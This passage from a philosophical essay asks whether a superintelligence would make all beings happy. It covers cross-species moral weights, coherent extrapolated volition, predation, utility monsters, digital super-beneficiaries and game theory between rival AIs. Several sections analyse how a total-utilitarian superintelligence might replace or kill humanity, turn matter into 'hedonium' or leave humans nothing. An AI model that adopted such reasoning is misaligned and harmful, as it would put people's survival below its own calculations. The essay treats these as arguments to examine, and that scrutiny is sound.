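| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
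| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The researchers adjusted the figures for the chance that an animal feels nothing. They could not measure the intensity of feeling directly, so they searched the scientific literature for traits that might go with it, such as complex decision-making and rich emotions. They also adjusted for the possibility that some animals have more moments of experience per second than humans do, which is one reason some of the high estimates exceed 1.

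The middle estimate for chickens compares how intense their experiences and a person's can be at a given time. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person, because people also live much longer. In one of Rethink Priorities' examples, a hen in a conventional cage is halfway down the negative part of her range, and moving to a cage-free barn brings her up to a quarter of the way down. If the good and bad halves of each species' range are equal, then on the middle estimate, keeping 12 hens in a cage-free barn instead of cages for a year does about as much good as one extra year of healthy human life. It takes 5 hens on the high estimate and 2,000 on the low one.

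These numbers also depend on two philosophical assumptions, hedonism and the principle that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Rethink Priorities thinks that dropping hedonism might reduce the estimates by about two thirds, but not by much more, because pleasure and pain matter on most other theories. It calls the figures placeholders and finds it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon.

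*Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* (Brobin, 2026) points out that much of the project's result comes from counting how many of 48 traits a species has. An animal that nobody has studied gets a low score even if it has the traits. Shrimp and bonobos both score as "social", although bonobos have much richer social lives. Bob Fischer, who led the project, replied that he agreed with all of Brobin's criticisms and had never taken the precise numbers very seriously. He still thinks that, if hedonism is true, the differences between species are probably small, and that anyone who claims a large difference should have to justify it.

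Small weights can still add up to a lot. *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* extends the project's assumptions to microbes and concludes that what we do to microbes would then matter much more than what we do to people. It reports that Fischer does not think the method works for silkworms or anything as simple. That limit is sensible, but a planner has to choose where to set it, and a superintelligence that set it lower might work mainly for the welfare of soil bacteria.

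### Same facts, different weights

One way to combine everyone's welfare is to give each being a weight and add up the results:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + ...

Here u₁ is the first being's welfare, w₁ is how much that welfare counts, and so on. A planner using this formula picks the option with the largest W. An impartial planner sets all the weights equal, provided that u measures everyone's welfare on the same scale.

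Suppose two planners have enough money for either a clinic or better barns. They agree that the clinic would add 10 units of welfare for people, that the barns would add 40 for hens, and that a unit is the same amount of welfare for a person as for a hen. Anna gives people and hens a weight of 1, so the clinic scores 10 and the barns score 40. Ben gives people a weight of 1 and hens 0.1, so for him the clinic scores 10 and the barns score 4. Anna would build the barns and Ben would build the clinic. More research on hens wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they already agree on how much the hens would gain.

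In ordinary arguments, it is harder to tell what a weight means. Someone who says a hen counts for a tenth of a person may believe that hens feel a tenth as much, which is a claim about hens, or he may believe, as Ben does, that the same amount of pain matters less in a hen. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* treats these as separate questions. Someone who confuses them might discount hens twice, once because they feel less and again because they are hens.

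The Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth made weighting the happiness of different beings look like pure science. Baccini (2025) explains in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* that Edgeworth wanted to divide resources to produce the greatest total pleasure. He weighted each being by its capacity for pleasure, which he thought depended on how far it had evolved. He reasoned that a being with a greater capacity gets more pleasure from each extra resource, so it should receive a larger share. Edgeworth wrote that "sound utilitarianism" had never meant a gorilla like the then-famous Mr. Pongo to count for one.

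He then applied the same reasoning to people. In 1877, he thought that what he called "the modern Aryan races" were close enough in evolution to deserve equal shares, but that the gaps between ancient races may have been larger. By 1879, he was defending privileges for men and the upper classes, and proposing that the "most advanced" should get more education. He admitted that nobody could measure capacity for pleasure precisely. He considered the objection that upbringing caused the differences, but dismissed it "in face of what is known about heredity".

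Under Edgeworth's formula, everyone gets an equal share if they have the same capacity for happiness, so more accurate beliefs about people's capacities would have removed much of the inequality he defended. But if some beings really do get more happiness from the same resources, as digital minds might, they would get larger shares under the formula however much the planner knows.

With greater knowledge, a planner could also learn whether crabs feel pain and what would make the artist happy. It might learn how intense a bee's experiences are, although there may be no exact answer for minds so unlike ours. It is less clear that knowledge could settle whether equal pain matters equally in every species, how much pleasure makes up for an hour of agony, or whether the artist should be cheerful or finish her pictures. Rethink Priorities considers the view that some individuals' welfare matters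 more than others' very hard to defend, and a moral realist may expect a superintelligence to discover that this view is false. If moral realism is false, the answers to these questions may simply be choices.

### Could a machine ask what everyone would want?

Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that designers need not make all these choices themselves. Under his proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, they could build a superintelligence to do what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act on these wishes where they agreed.

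The machine would build a detailed model of each person's mind, change the model as though that person had learned more and reflected longer, and work out what the person would then want. It would not alter anyone's brain. If a man wanted to ban a harmless food because he thought it was poisonous, the machine would not carry out his wish, because he would not want the ban if he knew the food was safe. Designers would give the machine the goal of carrying out people's considered wishes, so this approach does not assume that intelligence makes a mind good.

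But designers would still have to choose whose wishes to include. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that they cannot leave this choice to the machine, because it can't consult anyone's wishes until someone has specified whose to consult. Yudkowsky's usual version includes all humans alive at the time, so animals and digital minds benefit only if humans, after reflection, care about them.

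Moret compares this to a version that includes only the chief executive of the company that builds the machine, or only men. After enough reflection, the chief executive might come to care about everyone equally, but few other people would want to depend on that. Moret thinks animals have even less reason to rely on humans, who already cause them immense suffering for the sake of taste. A civilisation that ignored animals might also spread wildlife to other planets, or run simulations full of suffering minds.

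Moret proposes counting the wishes of every being that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient. Future beings are harder to include. If a machine tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create billions of digital minds with one easy wish each and satisfy them instead of us. Moret's machine would instead act at each moment on the wishes of those who already exist, and would include new minds once they come into existence. He expects existing minds to be careful about whom they create, because they would know that newcomers would get a say.

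One objection to counting animals' wishes is that predators might want violence. Moret answers that the wish to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest any being can have, so the victims' wishes would weigh heavily against large-scale violence. Yudkowsky objects that it would be unfair for programmers to impose the wishes of people who care about animals on those who don't. Moret replies that Yudkowsky himself wants to include children and people who have never heard of AI, and that hens are just as powerless and have just as much at stake.

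Yudkowsky also says that including only humans is simpler, but including only one person would be simpler still. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy worries that extrapolation would replace humanity with an improved version of itself. Moret points out that extrapolation would change only the models of people, though acting on the improved models' preferences might still mean changing us.

A more serious difficulty is what it would mean to extrapolate a squirrel's wishes. Moret admits that nobody has any idea what a squirrel would want if it knew more and thought faster, but he answers that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either. However, a person who reflects for longer starts with opinions about how to live, whereas a squirrel that could follow an argument would get most of its opinions from whoever improved it. The machine might do better to look after the interests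 the squirrel already has, such as food, safety and freedom from pain.

Including every sentient being also doesn't settle how much each one's wishes should count. If every being's wishes counted equally and insects are sentient, insects' wishes would far outnumber everyone else's. If stronger wishes counted for more, the machine would need something like welfare ranges to compare the strength of wishes across species.

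Moret is not sure that anyone should try to build his version. A machine that cared about digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then fail to recognise when they were suffering. A programming error could make it pursue the opposite of what every sentient being wanted. Pushing for the proposal could also provoke a backlash from people who want only humans included, and leave animals worse off than if nobody had suggested it.

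## Could all species and groups be happy at once?

Suppose a superintelligence wants every sentient being to be happy and has settled how much each one's happiness counts. It still has to decide what to do about a tiger stalking a deer. The tiger will starve if it never catches anything, and the deer will die if the tiger catches it. Their interests conflict even though neither animal has made a mistake that better information would correct.

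Parasites raise the same problem. A botfly larva grows by feeding under the skin of a living mammal. A vet who removes the larva relieves the host but kills the larva, which harms a moral patient only if the larva can feel.

Animals that have many young are in conflict with their own kind. Suppose a pair of frogs has 200 young and two of them live long enough to breed, which keeps the population steady. If a superintelligence saved all 200 and kept saving all their descendants, the next generation would have 20,000 frogs and the one after that would have two million. The pond could not feed them, so the frogs can't all have long and happy lives unless far fewer tadpoles hatch.

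People and animals also compete for land. *Humans are utility monsters*, an essay on an internet forum, observes that nobody who plans a hydroelectric dam adds up the harm to the squirrels in the valley. Counting that harm would be an improvement, but planners would still have to choose between flooding the valley and leaving it to the squirrels. A rich enough society could leave it to them and get its electricity elsewhere. Wealth is less useful when two peoples each want sole possession of the same holy hill.

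Some goods are scarce by definition. For example, only one singer can be the most admired in the world, even if a superintelligence gives every singer a better voice. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call the pleasure people get from status or from power over others "structurally scarce".

### Should anyone stop tigers from eating deer?

Jeff McMahan, the philosopher who imagined the Superchimps, thinks there is a strong moral reason to end predation if people ever learn how to do it safely. He first suggested this to newspaper readers in *The Meat Eaters* (2010). Most of their comments were critical, and many were indignant. He answered some of them in *The Moral Problem of Predation*.

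McMahan argues that suffering is bad for whoever experiences it. Being torn apart is as bad for a gazelle when a tiger does it as when a person does, and it can take a quarter of an hour or more. The gazelle also loses the rest of its life, including all the meals it would have enjoyed, while the tiger gains only one meal. Anyone who could prevent this without serious drawbacks therefore has a reason to do so, though McMahan thinks we have a stronger reason not to cause suffering ourselves.

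He says people could do it either by sterilising predators, so that the species gradually died out, or by making heritable genetic changes so that the predators' descendants ate plants.

The most common objection to ending predation is that it would backfire. Without predators, deer might multiply until they starved, which could be worse than being killed quickly. McMahan accepts this as a strong objection to almost any attempt today. But ecologists may learn to predict the effects, and people could keep deer numbers down with painless contraceptives. A superintelligence would presumably know far more ecology than we do, so the objection would be weaker if it made the attempt.

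Another objection, which does not depend on ignorance, is that a species such as the tiger is valuable in itself, apart from the value of each tiger's life. McMahan grants this but thinks suffering can outweigh that value. If a species lived in one remote valley and ate only people, hardly anyone would insist on preserving it for its own sake. He thinks the same reasoning applies to animal suffering, because pain is bad by its nature, whichever species feels it.

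The philosopher Tom Regan thought people should leave wild animals alone because the animals are generally competent to run their own lives. McMahan replies that in some species only about 1% of the young reach adulthood, which suggests they are not very competent at surviving. He compares leaving prey to their predators with leaving victims of genocide to deal with their killers on their own.

An ecologist told McMahan, "Your values are not the values of nature." McMahan answered that ecology can predict what will happen if the wolves disappear, but not whether that would be good or bad. His answer is fair, but it does not show that welfare is all that matters. Someone who values wild ecosystems for their own sake can fully understand the deer's pain and still want wolves.

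Some people already have to decide how much predation there will be, though few could abolish it. On an island in Lake Superior, inbreeding has weakened the wolves, and moose are multiplying. Some ecologists want to bring in new wolves. McMahan would rather control the moose by sterilisation once that becomes possible. He would also let the last few hundred Siberian tigers die out unless another predator would take their place.

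I find McMahan's case for a moral reason to intervene persuasive, but it does not show that tigers and deer can be happy together. Sterilised tigers would go on eating deer until they died, and then there would be no tigers. Deer would still get diseases and freeze in bad winters, as McMahan acknowledges.

### Dividing 100 units

Wanting everyone to be happy can mean wanting the greatest total happiness or wanting each group to do well, and these can require very different policies. Suppose a superintelligence has 100 units of resources to divide between hens, humans and digital minds. Each group's welfare is k times the square root of its share:

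welfare = k√x

Here x is the group's share of resources, and k measures how efficiently the group turns resources into welfare. In this invented example, k is 1 for hens, 2 for humans and 10 for digital minds. The square root gives diminishing returns, so each extra unit of resources helps less than the one before, and a group needs four times the resources to double its welfare.

To get the greatest total, the superintelligence should keep moving resources to whichever group would gain most from a little more, until a little more would help every group equally. With this formula, that happens when the shares are in proportion to k², or 1 : 4 : 100. These numbers add up to 105, so hens get 1/105 of the resources, humans get 4/105 and digital minds get the rest.

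| Aim | Shares of hens, humans, digital minds | Their welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 1.0, 3.8, 95.2 | 1.0, 3.9, 97.6 | 102.5 |
| Equal resources | 33.3 each | 5.8, 11.5, 57.7 | 75.1 |
| Equal welfare | 79.4, 19.8, 0.8 | 8.9 each | 26.7 |

Making welfare equal requires giving the most resources to the group that benefits least from them, so hens get about 79 units and digital minds get less than one. The hens are then about nine times as well off as when total welfare is greatest, but total welfare falls by about three quarters. An impartial planner who gives equal weight to equal amounts of welfare would choose the greatest total, shown in the first row, which leaves the hens with about 1% of the resources.

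With diminishing returns, a rich enough world could make every group well off even if nobody aimed at equality. If the superintelligence had 10,000 units and still maximised total welfare, hens would get about 95 of them and have a welfare of 9.8, which is more than they get from an equal-welfare division of 100 units.

But returns need not diminish. Suppose welfare is k times the share. Each unit then always produces 1 unit of welfare for hens, 2 for humans or 10 for digital minds. Total welfare is greatest when digital minds get all 100 units, which produces 1,000 units of welfare. Hens and humans would get nothing, even if there were a million times as much to divide.

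The square root is a reasonable model for a fixed number of individuals, who can eat only so much. A straight line is more realistic for a group that uses extra resources to add members. If twice as much land supports twice as many equally happy hens, it produces twice as much hen happiness.

### Utility monsters

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick described the extreme case, a "utility monster" that gains far more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone to sacrifice themselves to the monster, because that would increase total welfare. Nozick thought this was unacceptable.

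Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, defends utilitarianism by doubting that we can really imagine Nozick's utility monster. There may be a limit to how well a single life can go. Most people would rather have 50 more good years for certain than a 50% chance of 100 more and a 50% chance of dying now, so they apparently don't think 100 years would be twice as good as 50. When we try to picture the monster, we may instead picture an already happy creature becoming a little happier by eating us, which utilitarians would also consider a terrible outcome.

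Chappell then imagines a monster that can't die and is in agony at every moment. Resources that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. If nobody yet owned the resources, it seems right to give them all to the monster. He admits it is much less obvious that the rest of us should die to relieve it, though he thinks a utilitarian can defend this too. He suggests Nozick's example may seem worse because people think benefits matter more when they go to those who are badly off.

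This is a good reply to the objection that one individual should never outweigh everyone else, but it does less to stop a large population from doing so. The philosopher Derek Parfit noted that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but easy to imagine millions of lives. Their total welfare could be enormous even if each life were below Chappell's limit.

Humans may already treat other species as a utility monster would. *Humans are utility monsters* points out that democratic societies give almost no weight to the welfare of other species, including ants, which far outnumber people. The comparison is imperfect, because most people who build on an anthill have not calculated that they will gain more than the ants lose. A superintelligence might make that calculation and decide in favour of the ants.

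If a superintelligence cared only about total pleasure, it might turn all available matter into copies of whichever mind produced pleasure most efficiently. People sometimes call such matter hedonium. The deer, the tiger and the person would all become raw material, and so would Nozick's utility monster if another mind produced pleasure more efficiently.

In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill proposes a theory that avoids this result. Each additional near-duplicate life counts for less, so variety makes a world better. This brings back diminishing returns, since the billionth copy of a blissful mind would add almost nothing. According to *The Reified Referent*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no one benefits from the variety. MacAskill answered that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not what any individual experiences. Even if he is right,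 his theory does not guarantee humans a place, because a superintelligence could create a great variety of new minds without keeping any existing ones.

### Replacing everyone with someone happier

Total utilitarians hold that we should produce the greatest total welfare, counting those who would come into existence as well as those who already exist. The philosopher Dale Jamieson pointed out in 1984 that a total utilitarian would therefore have no objection to painlessly killing everybody and replacing them with equally happy people (discussed in Knutsson 2017). If the replacements would be even slightly happier, then on this view it would be wrong not to kill everyone, unless an even better option were available.

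Total utilitarianism would favour killing everyone even in a paradise, where all are free of suffering and delighted with life, if their successors would be happier overall. Knutsson compares this with negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering. It would favour painlessly ending a paradise to prevent a single future headache, if nothing else would prevent it and the killing caused no greater suffering elsewhere. Critics often cite such cases against negative utilitarianism, but Knutsson thinks total utilitarians are at least as vulnerable to them.

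Some utilitarians welcome replacement, at least if it is gradual. Torbjörn Tännsjö hopes that wiser and happier beings will take our place, and imagines a night sky in which every point of light is "a blissful robot". He compares this to older people making way for the young. But people who die of old age have usually had most of the life they could have had. Someone who dies at 30 so that a happier machine can exist loses decades of life, and the machine's happiness does not compensate her.

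Another reply is that killing everyone would almost never produce the most welfare in practice. The killers could fail, provoke a war or create miserable minds by mistake, and they would make it much harder for anyone to cooperate with them. These are strong reasons for a human utilitarian not to try, but they would be weaker for a superintelligence that could predict the results accurately and did not need anyone's cooperation.

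Utilitarians also say that people get better results by following firm rules against killing than by calculating the consequences every time. Knutsson answers that utilitarianism still implies that killing is right whenever it actually produces the most welfare. He adds that the best rule for one person may not be best for another, and that a powerful leader might do the most good by being ready to make an exception when enough welfare is at stake. A superintelligence would face decisions with that much at stake more often than any president.

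Some philosophers reject the assumption that we have a reason to create happy beings. Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version of this view, the welfare of possible successors is no reason to harm anyone who exists. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that the strict version would also give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. They find it more plausible to give existing people some extra weight. That would protect us only if the extra weight were large enough. Once the new minds existed, their welfare would count too.

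### Why digital minds could gain so much

Shulman and Bostrom argue that something like Nozick's monster could really exist. They call it a super-beneficiary, a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. They assume that suitably designed machines could be conscious, and they describe nine ways digital minds could have an advantage over us.

Two of these apply on almost any theory of welfare. Digital minds could multiply as fast as someone could supply hardware, whereas humans need nine months to produce a baby and many years to produce an adult. Digital minds could also take fewer resources to sustain, since they would not need food, houses or protection from disease. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life.

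Faster hardware would let digital minds fit more life into each year. Computer components already switch millions of times faster than human nerve cells fire, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than we do. A mind that ran 1,000 times as fast would experience 1,000 years for each of ours. Doubling its hardware would almost double its speed until it approached the limits of the technology. Its owner could therefore get nearly linear returns from wealth, which humans usually can't.

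Digital minds might also feel more pleasure than we do. Pleasure evolved because it led our ancestors to do things that helped them reproduce, so food becomes less enjoyable as we fill up and most delights become boring. Engineers could leave out these limits, and they might also make pleasures as intense as our worst agonies. Evolution favored intense pain more than intense pleasure because an animal in a fire can lose all its chances of having young within moments, while no single meal matters nearly so much.

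If welfare consists of getting what one wants, engineers could create minds whose wants are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. They might also try to give minds extremely strong wants, but it is harder to say what that would mean, because a choice shows only how much someone wants one thing compared with another. Choices alone give no obvious way to tell whether a machine wants its stars more than a woman wants her child to live.

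If knowledge, friendship and achievement are good in themselves, digital minds could have more of these too. They could understand more than any human, keep more friends for longer and pursue elaborate projects without getting tired.

The last possibility concerns the size of minds. The greatest total welfare would come from huge numbers of tiny minds if doubling a mind's size less than doubles its welfare, and from a few giant minds if it more than doubles it. The best size is unlikely to be that of human minds.

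*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways of outweighing humans. A single mind might gain more from a resource than any human could, or there might be very many minds that each gain no more than a human would. Only the first case fits their definition of a super-beneficiary. The distinction matters because people who would never sacrifice a city to one ecstatic machine might still sacrifice one city to save a thousand others. But a planner who adds up welfare would reach the same result in both cases.

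### A small share of a much larger world

A simple utilitarian would tell us to hand everything to the super-beneficiaries and die out once we were no longer useful to them. Most moral theories do not demand this, but Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary principles of fairness would still cause trouble. If a government paid every person, human or digital, the same basic income, the payment would fall as digital minds multiplied, until humans could no longer live on it. If everyone had one vote, digital minds would soon win every election.

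Shulman and Bostrom think it could be fair to restrict how fast digital minds copy themselves, or how their copies vote, if we would accept the same rules for humans with the same abilities. Restricting copying might seem discriminatory, but if humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably restrict that too. We might also require people who duplicated themselves to share one vote with their copies.

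They then compare three policies. Policy A gives everything to humans, policy B gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. For an ordinary human, it may be more than 90% as good as A, because digital minds could make the world enormously richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be 100 times today's total wealth.

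Policy C does well because super-beneficiaries and humans value resources differently. Super-beneficiaries get nearly linear returns, so losing 0.01% of the resources lowers their welfare by about 0.01%. Humans have diminishing returns, so their first small share gives them most of what they could want. The compromise would not satisfy someone who always wants more galaxies than his rival.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, apply similar reasoning to existing groups. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its size, 5% of it would pay every human $40,000 a year. They also imagine a planner who cares mainly about people who like meat and only slightly about animals. She allows factory farming in a poor society because it is cheap, but bans it in a rich enough one, where even her slight concern for animals outweighs the cost of a ban.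 This result depends on her having at least some concern for animals.

A superintelligence that valued only total welfare would have no such concern for humans in particular. It would choose B over C because it would not accept even a 0.01% loss. It would therefore choose C only if it had some other value, doubted its own theory, or had made a deal with someone able to enforce it. Shulman and Bostrom consider such an arrangement harder to keep stable than to describe. They also want any compromise to include strong measures against creating superhumanly miserable minds, since the methods that could produce bliss with few resources could also produce agony.

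### Changing what beings want

Some conflicts would remain no matter how rich the world became, such as those over who controls the holy hill or who tops the singing charts. A superintelligence could still try to end them by changing the beings involved.

Making all species and groups happy at once would not always require changing anyone. Bostrom and colleagues expect that bioengineered substitutes could let people enjoy meat without harming animals. Tigers could eat the substitutes too, though they might miss hunting. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people could alter their own taste buds to prefer plants. Someone who chose this change would still enjoy dinner, so it would be hard to say that the change went against their interests.

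The case of a singer who longs to be the best in the world is less clear. If a superintelligence removed this longing without asking her, she might be happier and stop envying her rivals, but theories of welfare disagree about whether this would help her, as they do about the artist and the drug. The change would serve her even by her old standards if she had wanted to be free of her ambition. But if she had valued her ambition above her comfort, the superintelligence would have ended the conflict by overruling her.

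McMahan's plan for grass-eating tigers would change only the descendants of living tigers, and these descendants would have different interests from the start. A grass-eating tiger might have a good life, but the hunting tigers before it would not benefit from that. This kind of redesign replaces one set of interests with another, even though no animal has to die early for it.

Engineers would have the same choice when they created digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest making a large majority of them happy and keen to protect humans. They acknowledge that many people would object if parents used genetic engineering to make their children obedient. But a child would have had some character without the engineering, whereas a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences. Engineers might also be able to make a digital mind want to protect humans without the guilt or inner conflict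 that such a wish might cause in a child.

Bostrom and colleagues think it may be possible to design a machine as intelligent as a human that has no interest in avoiding what we would call slavery. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their Forethought essay, warn that such servitude might still be bad even if the machine enjoyed it. It is hard to see what the machine would lose if welfare is only pleasure, but if freedom is good in itself, the machine would still lose something, and its enjoyment would make that loss harder to notice.

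A superintelligence with enough control over who comes into existence might be able to fill a world with beings whose interests don't conflict. Frogs would have two young each, singers would not care who was best, and nobody would want anyone else's land. Everyone in that world could be happy, but it would have no tigers that hunt and probably not many people like us. Its harmony would come from the choice of who exists, and our interests would not have converged with anyone else's.

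## Would intelligent rivals settle their conflicts to everyone's benefit?

Two superintelligences that cared only about themselves would still have a reason to avoid war, because war destroys things they both want. The argument that self-interest leads to convergence relies on reasons like this, but rivals can break a deal even when both see that it would be better for them.

### The prisoner's dilemma

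Suppose A and B have signed a treaty against building certain weapons. Each has to decide whether to keep it or secretly break it, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B keeps the treaty | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the treaty | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A breaks it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the treaty, A gets 5 by breaking it and only 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. A therefore does better by breaking the treaty whatever B does, which makes breaking it A's dominant strategy. The same reasoning applies to B, so both break the treaty and get 1, though both would have got 3 by keeping it. Greater intelligence would not help, because neither has made a mistake.

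The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes how, in 1950, Flood and Dresher persuaded colleagues to play a game like this a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists.

Rivals who expect to meet again have more to lose by cheating. Suppose each keeps the treaty until the other breaks it, and then breaks it in every later round. A cheat gets 5 once and then 1 per round for ever. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, d, which is how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. It is lower for a party that is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Keeping the treaty is at least as good as cheating when:

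3 + 3d + 3d² + ... ≥ 5 + d + d² + ...

The left side adds up to 3/(1 − d) and the right side to 5 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 0.5. If the parties instead play tit-for-tat, in which each copies the other's last move, d must be at least 2/3. The threshold is higher because the punishment is milder. A party that cheats can cooperate in the next round and then cheat again, alternating between 5 and 0.

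A superintelligence that expected to last millions of years might care a great deal about later rounds and might catch cheats sooner. But if both sides know which round is the last, they have no reason to keep the treaty in that round, because no punishment can follow. They then have no reason to keep it in the round before, and so on back to the first. People often cooperate until near the end anyway, but perfectly rational rivals who knew each other to be rational would cheat from the start.

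### Stable does not mean fair

*Perhaps the Golden Rule is a Nash Equilibrium assuming Sufficient Intelligence*, an essay replying to warnings about power-seeking AI, expresses in its title the hope that intelligent rivals would settle their conflicts to everyone's benefit. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party would gain by changing only its own. Treating others as you would like to be treated can be an equilibrium when patient equals meet repeatedly, but so can many less attractive arrangements.

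Suppose A breaks the treaty every other round while B always keeps it, and both will break it forever if either departs from this pattern. A averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5. B is exploited, but breaking the pattern would soon leave it with 1 per round. With a discount factor of 0.85, neither side gains by departing. It is also an equilibrium for both sides to break the treaty in every round.

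Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, almost any pattern of behaviour can be stable as long as it gives each of them more than they could secure alone. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) showed that almost any behaviour over a limited stretch of an endlessly repeated game passes the usual test of rational play.

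Intelligent rivals who could talk to each other would probably not keep breaking the treaty for ever, because both can do better. It is harder to say which better arrangement they would choose. B could hold out for equal terms, but A could hold out for 4, and making both cleverer would not favour either demand.

### Why rational rivals might still fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders ever go to war. He imagined two countries dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each at least $31. As long as fighting costs something and the parties don't enjoy gambling, there is normally a deal both prefer to war. Fearon gave three reasons why they might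 not reach it.

The first is private information. If each country is sure that it would win, war seems worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could correct this by sharing what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already written that there was bound to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. In 1904, Russia was confident that it could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not prove how good its army was, and revealing its plans would have made winning less likely.

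Greater intelligence would help with part of this problem. Analysts who have the same facts sometimes disagree about who would win because the question is too complicated for them, and more intelligent analysts should disagree less. But rivals would still have secrets, and greater intelligence would make them better at bluffing as well as at detecting bluffs. Machines might find ways to prove how strong they are without revealing their plans, but they would still need a reason to do so.

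The second reason is that the parties cannot commit to a deal. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't prevent this, because the victim of the first betrayal would be dead and unable to punish it.

The same problem can arise over the $100. Suppose whoever attacks first has an 80% chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth $60, so each side needs at least $60 to accept peace, and together they need $120. If both attack at once, each can expect only $30, although an even split would give each $50.

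A shift in power can also lead to war. Suppose the two countries divide $100 every year for ten years, and whoever wins a war keeps all the remaining payments. They are equally strong this year, but from next year A would have a 90% chance of winning. An even split every year would give B $500, more than the $480 it could expect from a war now. But next year B could expect only $70 from a war over the remaining $900, so A could offer it about $70 in total for those nine years. Even if A let B have the whole $100 this year, B would end up with only about $170. B therefore attacks now, unless A can bind itself to keep splitting the money evenly. As Fearon emphasises, B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it has no fear that A will ever attack.

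The parties in these examples understand each other perfectly, so greater intelligence would not be enough without a way to make promises binding. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible. That would be a major advance, but rivals would first have to get through the period before such contracts existed. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that Fearon's first two reasons, especially commitment problems, contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war over advanced AI.

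Fearon's third reason is that some goods can't be divided, like the holy hill that two peoples each want for themselves. He finds this less convincing, because the parties can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Intelligent negotiators should be good at devising such schemes, but their followers may reject them. A quarrel over who should be king of Spain helped start the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. The two candidates could in principle have taken turns, but nobody at the time would have accepted that.

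### What the strong owe the weak

Avoiding war does not mean both sides benefit. If A has a 95% chance of winning Fearon's war, B would lose $15 on average by fighting. B would rather accept nothing than fight, so A can take the whole $100 without a war.

In *Of Justice*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not bind us. They could not own anything we wanted to take, and our relations with them would be "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other".

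He thought this was plainly our situation with animals. He said Europeans had imagined they were in the same position towards the native peoples they colonised, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even humanity. In many nations, he wrote, men had reduced women to something like slavery, but women could commonly break up the men's alliance by charming them. Human groups usually have some way to resist or win allies, so the self-interested route is more promising for them than for animals.

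The philosopher David Gauthier tried to base all of morality on mutual advantage in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that, on his theory, self-interested people do best by becoming disposed to keep agreements with others who share that disposition, because they can then trust one another and escape prisoner's dilemmas. The terms of an agreement should minimize the largest concession anyone makes, relative to what that person could have hoped to gain. Nobody may bargain with advantages they gained by making others worse off, so a slaveholder could not count his slaves as assets.

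But this gives the strong no reason to bargain with someone who can neither help nor harm them. Farmers, for example, would gain nothing by offering a hen better terms, because they can already take her eggs without her consent. Her inability to sign a contract is not the real difficulty, because the agreement is hypothetical. Eggers argues in *Applied ethics* that such theories do not exclude every being that cannot make an express agreement.

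Some philosophers have tried to show that agreements made for mutual benefit can include the weak. One proposal treats care for disabled people as a form of insurance, which would benefit everyone because anyone might need care one day. But people who know they are healthy have less reason to pay the same premium as those who already need care. Another proposal is that people who depend on care contribute by helping to build trust, which makes agreements easier to enforce.

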